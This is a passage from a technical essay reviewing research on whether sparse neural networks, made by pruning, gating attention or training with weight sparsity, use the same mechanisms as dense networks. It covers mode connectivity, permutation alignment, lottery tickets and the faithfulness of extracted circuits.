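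One of the post's authors replied that a single extra neuron would solve the problem. The third neuron gradually takes over x₂ from the second, the second takes over x₁ from the first, and the first takes over x₂ from the third. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) describes the same manoeuvre. The algorithm is the same at both ends of this path, but an explanation that refers to particular neurons at one end would be wrong at the other.

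Adding neurons does not guarantee that low-loss paths connect the best solutions. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network of any width, there is a dataset for which some of the best solutions are not connected, even though a network with two hidden neurons can fit that dataset perfectly. In practice, the solutions that training finds do seem to be connected.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of dense networks from different random starting weights. They then looked for a curve connecting each pair by placing an adjustable point in weight space and training it to keep the loss low along the whole curve. The table gives test errors for three of their image classifiers. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

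| Network and dataset | Error of the trained networks | Highest error on the straight line | Highest error on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

Guessing among ten classes would give an error of 90%, so the straight line between two good networks can pass through useless ones while a curve avoids them. The same happened with a small language model, whose perplexity (a measure of how uncertain it is when predicting the next word) rose from 79 to 616 on the straight line but only to 84 on the curve.

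Draxler and colleagues independently found similar paths with a method from molecular physics, which treats the path as an elastic band and pulls it towards lower loss. They compared ten solutions for each design. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the test error was 8.5% at the ends of the path and at most 8.9% along it. For a network with a single narrow convolutional layer, it rose from 21.4% to 23.6%. In general, the barriers became smaller as networks became wider and deeper, which suggests that spare capacity makes the paths possible.

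The networks along these curves don't all make the same predictions. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a ResNet-164 at one end of a curve with those of networks further along. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along, the average was as accurate as an average of the two endpoints. Averaging the endpoints lowered the error from about 24.4% to 22.0%, which could not have happened if their predictions had been identical. Small steps at nearly constant loss can therefore add up to a real change in behaviour, though this doesn't prove that the algorithm has changed.

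None of these networks was sparse. Garipov and colleagues mention a follow-up that found such curves between networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, which is the closest result to a comparison between sparse and dense training.

Buck doubted that this would apply to the most capable systems. He expected a proof of connectedness to need networks much larger than their task, whereas the real world is probably "larger" than any AI system we train. If so, Steiner's objection is also weaker, because there would be little room for a second network. But the skeleton argument would still have a problem, because spare capacity is what makes low-loss paths exist, even though it also lets the machinery change along them. In a network with little spare capacity, the machinery may be harder to replace, but there is less reason to think that a path exists.

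### What straight paths add

The parameters of every network on a straight line between two others are a weighted average of theirs, so the path can't be chosen to introduce a new mechanism. A straight low-loss path should therefore be better evidence of similarity than a curved one.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues looked for straight low-error paths between copies of the same network. They made two copies at a chosen point in training, then trained each on the data in a different random order. When they copied ResNet-20 at the very start, averaging the weights of the two finished networks gave a network that did no better than guessing. When they copied it after 3% of training, the error stayed nearly constant along the straight line between the finished networks. For ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet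 dataset, they had to wait until 20% of training to get this result.

According to *Model Merging* (2026), if loss stays flat along the straight line between the weights of two copies of a network, the copies also share the sparse subnetwork found by deleting the smallest weights and retraining. This is the closest evidence here for a shared sparse structure, but the copies started from the same weights, and the subnetwork came from pruning, not an L1 penalty.

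Networks trained from different starting weights have their neurons in different orders, which could explain why loss rises along the straight line between them. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that most solutions found by gradient descent would have no barrier between them if we reordered their neurons correctly. The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its two ends.

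In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed practical ways to reorder one network's neurons to match another's. One method pairs the two networks' neurons so that their activations on the training data match as closely as possible. Another compares the weights directly, improving the order of one layer at a time while keeping the others fixed. After reordering, they found no loss barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, though one remained on ImageNet. They also constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering can connect. The network's design therefore doesn't guarantee that solutions line up, so training must favour those that do.

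If two paired neurons had unrelated functions, their average would probably perform neither well. The result suggests that independently trained dense networks often use similar components in a different order, as the skeleton proposal would also predict. But *Mode Combinability* (2023) notes that Ainsworth and colleagues demonstrated the effect only in networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual.

Extreme width allows another explanation. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a recent finding that as networks become wider, straight low-loss paths tend to appear even without reordering, because the averaged network behaves more and more like an ensemble of the two. To see how this could happen, suppose that two ReLU networks with one hidden layer use entirely different neurons. Averaging their weights halves both the incoming and the outgoing weights of every neuron, so the output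 is

¼·f_A(x) + ¼·f_B(x).

This ranks the classes exactly as an average of the two networks' outputs would. The averaged network can therefore classify well even though its two halves have nothing in common.

### Networks with known differences

All these experiments compare networks whose mechanisms nobody knows. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) instead created networks with a known difference in mechanism. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, in a position that depended on the class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box's position, which is easier than recognising the object in the picture. Networks trained without boxes had to use the picture, and they ignored a box when one was added.

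Lubana and colleagues found curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of network, but no straight ones, even after reordering the neurons. This is direct evidence against the claim that mechanisms cannot change along a low-loss path. They also state a theorem that such a path always exists if the networks are large enough. They conjecture that two networks use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after allowing for symmetries.

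They then tried to change a network's mechanism. They took a network trained on images, 60% of which had boxes, and trained it further on 2,500 images without boxes. With a small learning rate, it continued to rely on the boxes. Its accuracy was 98.7% when the box was in the right place and 17.5% when the box's position was random. When they kept the box but swapped the picture, the network still gave the answer that matched the box 90.1% of the time.

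Another version of this training deliberately created a high barrier on the straight line back to the original network and pushed the network to represent images with and without boxes in the same way. The network's accuracy was 71.5% with the box in the right place and 73.4% with it in a random place. It followed the box only 8.75% of the time when the picture was wrong. The barrier and the change of mechanism occurred together, as the conjecture would suggest.

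This may help explain why the sparse networks of Udell and colleagues stayed similar to their dense originals. Most of the L1 training started from a finished network and used the same data, so little in the training pushed the network to replace a mechanism that already worked. The sparse version could then be a good guide to that dense network without providing information about others.

Lubana and colleagues define a network's mechanism by the changes to its input that it can ignore. Two networks that both rely on an object's shape and ignore its background would count as similar, even if they recognised the shape in completely different ways. Similarity in this sense is closer to having the same outputs on altered inputs than to sharing an algorithm.

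### Transformers

Two transformers can differ by a rotation of the residual stream as well as by the order of their neurons, so reordering neurons is not enough to align them. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small dense transformers from different random starting weights, some on images and some on text. They aligned each pair by reordering neurons and attention heads and rotating the residual stream, none of which changes what a network computes. They trained the alignment to lower the loss of networks near the middle of the straight line between the two aligned networks' weights.

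| Alignment | Barrier, image transformer on CIFAR-10 | Barrier, small GPT-2 model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Reordering and rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The rotation removed all of the barrier for the image transformers and most of it for the language models. Independently trained transformers may therefore have much more in common than a neuron-by-neuron comparison would show.

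The same method could test whether an L1-trained transformer corresponds to a dense one. It would make sense to rotate the dense network, since rotating the sparse one would fill in its zeros. Theus and colleagues did not try this, but they did compare dense image transformers, one with a residual stream twice as wide as the other's. The loss rose noticeably near the smaller network, and they found a zero-loss path only by shifting the average towards the larger one.

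## Making a trained dense network sparse

Theus and colleagues had to reorder neurons and rotate residual streams before they could compare two separately trained transformers. We can skip this step if we make the sparse network from the dense one, because each component keeps its label.

A sparse network is most likely to correspond to a dense one when it is made from that dense network, because the two start out identical and every later difference comes from the procedure that made one of them sparse. This is also the most useful case in practice, because interpreters usually want to understand a particular dense model. But the procedure has to remove a lot of the network before the result is readable, and the network usually needs more training afterwards to repair the damage, and both steps can change how it works.

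The main studies delete weights, close attention edges, or rewrite each weight matrix as a product of sparser ones. They don't use an L1 penalty on the weights.

### Lottery tickets and pruned image classifiers

Pruning can often remove 90% of a network's weights, usually the smallest, without harming accuracy, but the remaining sparse network is usually hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found sparse networks that do train well. They repeatedly pruned a trained network, reset the remaining weights to their original starting values and retrained it, as in the later work on the sparse digit classifier. The resulting "winning tickets" often had less than 10–20% of the original weights, yet they learned at least as fast as the dense network and reached similar accuracy. The same connections did worse when given new random starting values.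 The hypothesis is that a dense network contains such a subnetwork before training begins. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, without testing it, that dense training mainly trains a subset of weights that happen to start at good values. If so, the winning ticket would show roughly which connections the dense network's mechanism uses.

Later work suggests that tickets train well because they relearn the particular solution found by the pruned network that supplied their connections. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) compared tickets with those pruned networks. For a ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights removed, the two disagreed on 9% of ImageNet images, and loss stayed low along the straight line between their weights. When the same connections started from new random values, the disagreement was 20% and there was a high-loss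 barrier on the line. Separately trained and pruned networks disagreed on 16%. The pattern of zeros therefore doesn't determine the solution, which counts against the idea that we could read the mechanism from the pattern of surviving connections.

The tickets can also drift away from the dense network over many rounds of pruning. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, removed about 20% of the remaining weights in each round. At higher sparsities, each network that kept its accuracy had a straight low-error path to the next one. But the dense network did not always have such a path to the sparsest accurate one, and on ImageNet, error rose along the straight line between the earliest and last accurate networks.

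Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, studied what individual units recognise. They compared the image regions that activated each of 2,048 units in the last layers of a ResNet-50 with human labels such as colours, objects and scenes. Pruning never increased the number of interpretable units, and reduced it only once accuracy also began to fall. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those recognised the same concept as before. A little over half of the originally interpretable units therefore kept their concept, even though Frankle and Bau reset the network almost to the start of training after each round of pruning. They did not compare these networks with a dense one that they had reset and retrained without pruning, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from pruning.

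### Closing attention edges in language models

Draye and colleagues' procedure for making attention sparse involves much longer retraining. In standard attention, a token compares its query vector q with the key vector k of each token it can draw on, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. No edge is ever exactly zero. The gates that Draye and colleagues add make exact zeros possible. Each gate opens with probability

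σ(qᵢ · kⱼ),

where σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A closed gate multiplies the edge by zero. The gates use the queries and keys that the model already computes, so training can start from the dense model's weights.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates subject to a limit on the loss. The limit was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, whose original loss was 2.25. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the limit and decreases when it is above. The method resembles an L0 constraint on attention edges instead of weights. An extra term in the objective keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original, so similar outputs are expected, and the more interesting question is how the model's internal computation changed.

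With 0.22% of GPT-2's edges open, a token has on average far fewer than one open edge per head. To find the circuit for a task, Draye and colleagues ranked components by how much replacing each one's activation with one from a slightly altered prompt changed the model's preference for the right answer. They then kept the fewest top-ranked components that preserved 90% of that preference. Copying a sequence of letters required 61 attention heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

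Training had already closed nearly all the edges, so the edge counts are weaker evidence of a simpler computation than the head counts are. However, a head also stops being counted if all its gates close.

In one example, Draye and colleagues used the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" and looked for the heads that carry information from "large" to the prediction "small". Five heads accounted for 80% of the effect in the sparse model, while the dense model needed more than forty. The five heads work in parallel, reading from the position of "large" and writing to the last position. This is much easier to follow. It may be a fair summary of what the dense model's heads do together, or it may be a new and simpler method that the dense model does not use.

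Draye and colleagues compared the two versions of GPT-2 more directly on two tasks: naming the right person at the end of a sentence, and completing a year so that it is later than an earlier one. When they ranked the heads by importance in both models, 40–50% of the top heads were the same, though they reported no chance level for this overlap. They also compared the open edges of each sparse head with an equal number of the strongest edges of the same head in the dense model. Only 5–10% of these edges matched, compared with 2–5% when they paired heads at random.

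One mechanism also largely disappeared. In the original GPT-2, the heads in most layers direct much of their attention to the first token of the text. In the sparse version, this happens mainly in the first three layers and hardly at all from the sixth onwards. A likely reason is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to attend to something, whereas a gate can switch the edge off. Someone who studied only the sparse model would not learn that the dense one does this.

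Draye and colleagues think the dense model's circuits are too spread out to interpret, and they want the extra training to reorganise the computation, so they don't see these differences as a failure. Reorganising makes sense if the sparse model is going to replace the dense one, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use the sparse model to explain the dense one. At least half of the heads that matter most in the sparse model are not among the top heads of the dense one, and we can learn almost nothing from the sparse model about which tokens a given head connects in the dense one. Even a head that is important in both could have a different function in each.

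The real correspondence could be closer than these numbers suggest, for two reasons. First, a head that ranks first in the sparse model and thirtieth in the dense one might still belong to the dense model's much larger circuit, but a comparison of equally long lists would miss this. Second, Draye and colleagues compared the original GPT-2 with a sparse version that had received 1.2 million steps of extra training, on sequences of only 64 tokens. A copy trained for just as long with all gates open might have changed too, so we don't know how much of the reorganisation is due to sparsity.

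### Pruning a vision transformer

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) includes a control of this kind. The study removes 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Two more passes through the training data then restore some of the lost accuracy, while the deleted weights stay at zero. The control is a copy of the dense model that gets the same extra training without pruning.

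Zhang mainly used a method called Wanda to choose which weights to delete. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose one weight is 0.3 and its input is usually about 10, while another weight is 1 and its input is usually about 0.1. Pruning by size alone would delete the first weight and change the neuron's sum by about 3, whereas Wanda would delete the second and change it by about 0.1.

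An L1 penalty would make the same choice as Wanda in this example. If the loss is half the squared error in the neuron's sum, and the input has typical size s, the earlier one-weight calculation gives a weight of zero whenever |a|s² is at most λ. This product is 30 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. Wanda is therefore closer to an L1 penalty than pruning by size is, at least in how it selects weights. But Wanda selects weights only once, and the network can't adapt during the selection.

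Pruning made the weights more modular. To measure this, Zhang divided the neurons in each block into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. The modularity gap is how much weaker the connections between groups are than they would be if the same weights were placed at random.

| | Dense | Dense, trained further | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
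| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well single neurons separate classes (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

In the third row, the neurons of the 70%-pruned model are worse at telling classes apart than those of the original dense model. Neurons in the model given extra training without pruning were even worse at this, so the comparison with the original doesn't show that pruning caused the decline. The modularity gap did not change with training alone, so pruning must have caused its increase. Most of that increase comes from which weights were deleted. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights among their existing positions, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 rather than 0.54.

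If modular weights meant simpler decisions, the circuits for individual classes should have become smaller. A class circuit here is a set of nodes (activations at 74,160 places in the network) that can reproduce the model's decisions about one class when every other node is fixed at its average value. Zhang found these sets by training a switch for each node and penalizing each node left on. The switches were trained to match the model's own decisions, because training on the correct labels could have rewarded a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes.

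Circuit sizes are hard to compare fairly across models, because a circuit can be small simply by reproducing its model badly. Zhang measured fidelity with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For each class, Zhang took the lowest score among all the models as the common target and trimmed every circuit to the smallest size that still reached it. For the American alligator, the dense model's circuit scored 0.72 and the least faithful one scored 0.68. Trimming the dense model's circuit to the 0.68 target reduced it from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes.

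Another problem comes from LayerNorm, an operation in transformers that divides activations by their spread to keep them at a standard size. If ablating most nodes halves the spread, LayerNorm doubles the remaining activations. A few nodes can then perform computation that they don't perform in the full model. Zhang prevented this with a clamp, which makes LayerNorm divide by at least the spread found in the full model. Without the clamp, κ fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model's circuits but only from 0.74 to 0.70 for those of the 90%-pruned model. The pruned circuits would then have looked smaller than they are.

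With these precautions, pruning did not shrink the circuits, which contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 15.8% in both pruned models. In a separate comparison, the control's circuits were 0.24 percentage points larger than the dense model's, and the 70%-pruned model's were 0.58 points larger than the control's. The circuits of different classes didn't become more separate either.

The result looks very different if we count weights. The pruned circuits had about 3 times fewer weights than the dense ones at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%. However, the circuits are sparse because the whole network is. Deleting 70% or 90% of the weights at random would leave any part of the network with about 3.3 or 10 times fewer weights.

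Pruned networks are also more fragile, which might make their circuits larger, since a fragile model may need more nodes to work at all. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy and the 70%-pruned one kept 50%. As a check, Zhang replaced the nodes outside each circuit with their activations on other images instead of their averages. For pruned models that had recovered by imitating the dense model's outputs, the circuits were still larger than the dense model's at 70% sparsity, but not clearly different at 90%. Pruning did not make the circuits clearly smaller in any of the tests.

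### Applying dense explanations to pruned networks

The study provides better evidence for a correspondence in the opposite direction, from the dense network to the sparse one. Zhang pruned the dense model to 70% sparsity in one step, without further training, and then, for each class, restored some of the deleted weights from that class's circuit in the dense model. This undid 93% of the total damage to the classes, measured by the log probability of the right answer. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, random sets of nodes, or outside the circuit undid at most 42%. Accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48% with pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored the alligator circuit.

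So the dense circuit shows where the pruned network broke, because a pruned network without retraining is just the dense network with parts missing. There was also a weaker link after retraining: at 90% sparsity, classes with larger circuits in the dense model tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.4.

Others have tested whether descriptions of a dense language model's activations still fit after pruning. These descriptions come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of features and represent each activation as a combination of a few of them. Here the sparsity is in the features, not the weights. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, derive a limit on how much worse the dictionary can fit. If the typical error was e before pruning, it is at most

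e + (1 + L)ε

afterwards, where ε is the typical change that pruning causes in the activations and L is the most by which the autoencoder can magnify a change in its input. In the earlier example, pruning by size caused a change of 3 and Wanda a change of 0.1, so Wanda should preserve the fit better. This is what Gupte and colleagues found in four language models that they did not retrain. With every pruning method, the fit suffered most in the middle layers.

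However, a dictionary can describe a pruned model's activations well even after the computation that uses them has broken down, so a good fit is not enough. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied a dictionary made for the dense language model Gemma 3 1B to a version with half its weights removed by Wanda. The dictionary left only 2.4% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 1.1% in the dense model. Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable at this sparsity. But the pruned model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, so it could hardly predict text any more.

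They also trained new dictionaries on the dense and pruned models and looked for matching features. At 30% sparsity, 67% of Gemma 3's features had a close match after pruning with Wanda. But two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starts shared fewer than 4% of their features, so much of the agreement between the dense and pruned models must come from starting both dictionaries in the same way. Matching features were no more important to the model's output than features without a match.

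### Why sparse attention simplified circuits and pruning did not

Draye and colleagues found much smaller circuits and Zhang didn't, but both can be right because they made different things sparse. Draye and colleagues kept the weights dense and removed attention edges, which limits how many tokens can exchange information. Zhang deleted weights but kept every attention edge, so a network missing 70% of its weights can still move information between any two parts of an image.

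Their methods also gave the networks different opportunities to change. Draye and colleagues included the number of open gates in the training objective for more than a million steps, so any change that let the model work with fewer edges was an improvement. Zhang used a score to choose which weights to delete, then trained the network only to recover accuracy, with nothing to favour a simpler computation. Zhang similarly suggests that training with sparsity can organise a computation around it, while pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. The language models that Gao and colleagues trained with sparse weights from the start fit this explanation, since their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of comparable dense models.

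Some of the disagreement may be due to measurement. GPT-2 also contains LayerNorm, and Draye and colleagues don't describe a clamp. For each model, they tried replacing the missing activations with zeros and with averages, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. I doubt measurement explains a drop from 61 heads to 9, but it could explain part of a difference as small as 1.4 times.

These results suggest a trade-off in using a sparse version of a dense network to understand the original. Long training under a sparsity objective can make the circuits simpler, but it can also replace the mechanisms we wanted to understand. Pruning with little or no retraining keeps more of the original network, including its complexity. This trade-off would explain both results, but two studies that differ in so many ways can't establish it as a general rule.

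An L1 penalty on a trained network's weights would probably act more like the gates than like pruning, because it remains part of the objective while the network adapts. Ziyin and Wang made a trained ResNet50 sparse this way but compared only its accuracy with the original's. Nobody in these studies checked whether such a network's circuits become simpler, or whether they still match the dense network's circuits.

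Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to avoid the trade-off by changing the description of the dense network instead of its computation. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices with a limited number of nonzero entries. This inserts a layer of new units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. Even a dense matrix can have this kind of structure. For instance, if 100 inputs affect 100 outputs only through their weighted sum, the matrix has 10,000 nonzero weights, but one new unit with 100 incoming and 100 outgoing connections can replace them.

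Yan and colleagues choose A and B so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as W on typical activations. Because the product has to imitate W, there is much less room for the model's method to change. They replaced single matrices in GPT-2 and in several Qwen language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. At equal fidelity to the original model, their circuits needed fewer units and connections than those from competing methods. But when they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 at once, the small errors accumulated, and they had to retrain the nonzero entries to recover the model's performance.

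## Sparse and dense language models trained separately

Gao and colleagues apply their L0 constraint while training a language model, rather than making a finished dense model sparse. They compare the resulting sparse models with dense models that are also trained on Python code but play no part in training the sparse ones. The original claim calls for this comparison, except with an L1 penalty instead of an L0 constraint. Because the two networks share no labels, we can compare only their behavior or, if we can work them out, the steps of their algorithms.

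### Training and pruning

At the start of training, every weight can be nonzero. Over the first half, Gao and colleagues steadily lower the number of nonzero weights they allow, then hold it constant. At every step, the optimiser updates all the weights, including those at zero, and the smallest are then set to zero. A weight that was set to zero can therefore return if a single update makes it larger than one of the weights that had been kept.

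This method sets the number of nonzero weights separately from the width of the network. Widening a model without allowing it more nonzero weights lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller. Keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still a problem. The models also include one dense part, a table that predicts the next token from the current one alone, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs of tokens.

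Sparse models need a hundred to a thousand times as much compute as dense ones, partly because of hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose cores. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered, so they don't form the dense blocks that the faster rate requires. For now, the extra compute limits the comparison between sparse and dense models to small ones.

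Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to measure how readable a model is. Each task is a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and in another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then search for the smallest circuit that can still do each task. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between them. Every node has a switch, and training adjusts only the switches to lower the sum of the task loss and a penalty for each node left on. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

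This is how Gao and colleagues found the 16-fold difference in circuit size between a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on ordinary code. But they measure size mainly by the number of edges, and a dense network has almost every possible edge. The circuits in Zhang's pruned image classifiers also had far fewer weights, but no fewer nodes.

A replication suggests that the result is not limited to edge counts. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple children's stories under the same kind of L0 constraint and counted nodes. On two tasks that involve choosing a pronoun, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

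### Closing a quotation and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely.

1. The first layer reads the opening quotation mark. One of its neurons, the quote detector, is positive for both single and double quotes. Another, the type classifier, is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
2. Much later, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is always about the same, so the head attends to wherever the key is large, which is the opening quote.
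3. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token. A positive value makes a double quote more likely and a negative value a single one.

Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The softmax gives the opening quote e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94% of the attention. If the classifier is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head adds 0.94 or −0.94. The circuit needs both neurons because the key must be large for either kind of quote, while the value must differ between them.

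Gao and colleagues checked the claim about the query by holding the query constant over all their training data. This raised the loss less than a fifth as much as deleting the head's output did. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections are to parts of the model outside this task's circuit.

For nested lists, the model must output either one closing bracket or two. Opening brackets activate a detector, and an attention head in layer 2 averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far. The model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then turns the depth into a choice between one bracket and two. This head divides its attention between the tokens and a learned constant, and the tokens get the larger share only if the depth is large enough.

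An average over all tokens is a poor way to count brackets, because the average also depends on the length of the text. The table illustrates this with a detector that outputs 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the circuit closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two |
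| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the full, unpruned sparse model. The size of the second error, which they call "context dilution", varied with the activation of the channel that stores the depth.

The simple description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the model also uses for this task. Gao and colleagues consider them redundant. For example, layer 3 seems mainly to amplify the depth signal from layer 2. Replacing layer 3's contribution with a linear function of the earlier signal raised the loss about a sixth as much as deleting it did. They warn that using this kind of simplification freely can hide superposition.

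### What the dense models share

Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers learn the same circuit motifs, and they offer two pieces of behavioural evidence.

The same tokens are hard to predict for both sparse and dense models. Their losses on individual tokens are strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starts. However, any competent model will predict a closing bracket more easily than a new variable name, and two models can both have a high loss on the same token while making different mistakes.

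The other, more specific evidence is that context dilution also works on dense models of similar ability, which fail to close long nested lists correctly. Gao and colleagues found this weakness by studying a sparse circuit, without analysing the dense models. We would hope for such a shared weakness if the two kinds of model correspond, and knowing about it already helps someone who wants to know where a dense model will fail.

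Networks that don't average over their context can also fail in this way, so the failure is not strong evidence of a shared algorithm. Softmax weights always add up to 1, which means that dilution can affect other methods too. For example, a dense model might have a head that searches for opening brackets, giving each one a score of 3 and every other token a score of 0. Two opening brackets would get 83% of the attention in a context of ten tokens, but only 17% in a context of 200. This model would also fail on long lists, but it would be wrong to describe it as an averaging network. A dense model might also fail simply because long nested lists were rare in its training data.

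We could rule out some of these explanations with further tests. If adding stray brackets in a comment made the dense model close long lists correctly again, rarity would be a less likely cause. Extra brackets would help whether the head averages or searches, but its attention pattern would distinguish the two, because an averaging head attends to all tokens about equally, while a searching head favours brackets. Gao and colleagues conclude only from the attack that the weakness is not peculiar to weight-sparse models.

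### Whether the circuits describe the sparse model

An explanation must be true of the sparse model before we can carry it to a dense one. Drori found that circuits can be small, readable and accurate on their task but still misdescribe the model they came from.

Drori pruned much as Gao and colleagues did, but set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave much smaller circuits. A circuit of about 10 nodes was enough for the simplest task, which is to continue a prompt such as "when mia was at the park," with "she".

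Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had never learned to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. Choosing which nodes to keep is evidently a kind of training. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes out of 10,000, and some of those sets perform a task that the whole network does not. The nonsense circuit had to be larger, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few.

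The weights in Drori's circuits stay unchanged, whereas the winning tickets of the lottery ticket hypothesis are trained further after pruning. One reader initially equated the two, comparing the process to searching through scraps of metal until one works as a screw, but accepted the correction.

Pruned circuits were also misleading on real tasks. In the full model, one attention head moved information about gender by attending strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had no keys or queries, so the head attended equally to all tokens. It still worked because the values it kept were large only at names. Anyone who read this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, although the head does find it in the full model.

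Pruning also changed the function of some nodes. In a pruned circuit for choosing between "him" and "her", one node was positive at the last token if the first person in the sentence was female, and it suppressed "him". In the full model, its activation at the last token did not depend on the first person. Another node classified sentences as questions after pruning but not before.

The failure that matters most in practice occurs on inputs outside the set used for pruning. In this task, the pronoun should match the first of two people. Drori pruned only on sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit can succeed with a shortcut, giving the pronoun that does not match the second person.

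| Prompt | Matches the first person | Opposite of the second person |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him | him |
| when rita was at the house, alex hugged … | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged … | him | her |

The full sparse model was right 89% of the time when the two genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from these runs gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders were the same. Other runs found circuits that handled both cases, so the explanation one gets can depend on the random start of the search.

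LayerNorm causes part of the problem because it can magnify what little remains after pruning, as Zhang also found. Holding its scale fixed made the circuits much larger, and it improved their answers on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened them in another.

These results do not directly refute Gao and colleagues' circuits. As Drori says, deleting nodes by setting them to their averages may be safer, though the pronoun task then takes about 100 nodes. Performance also collapsed when Gao and colleagues deleted their circuits from the full model, which is evidence that the nodes matter but not that they do what the circuit suggests. The bracket circuit has better support because it correctly predicted errors that the full model makes on unusual inputs, a kind of test that Drori's shortcut circuits fail.

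Still, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. A stricter standard would let them replace any node outside the circuit with its value on some other input, and they found this much harder to satisfy than replacement with an average. They argue that using averages is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. The nonsense task makes me doubt this, although it isn't a direct test because Drori used zeros instead of averages.

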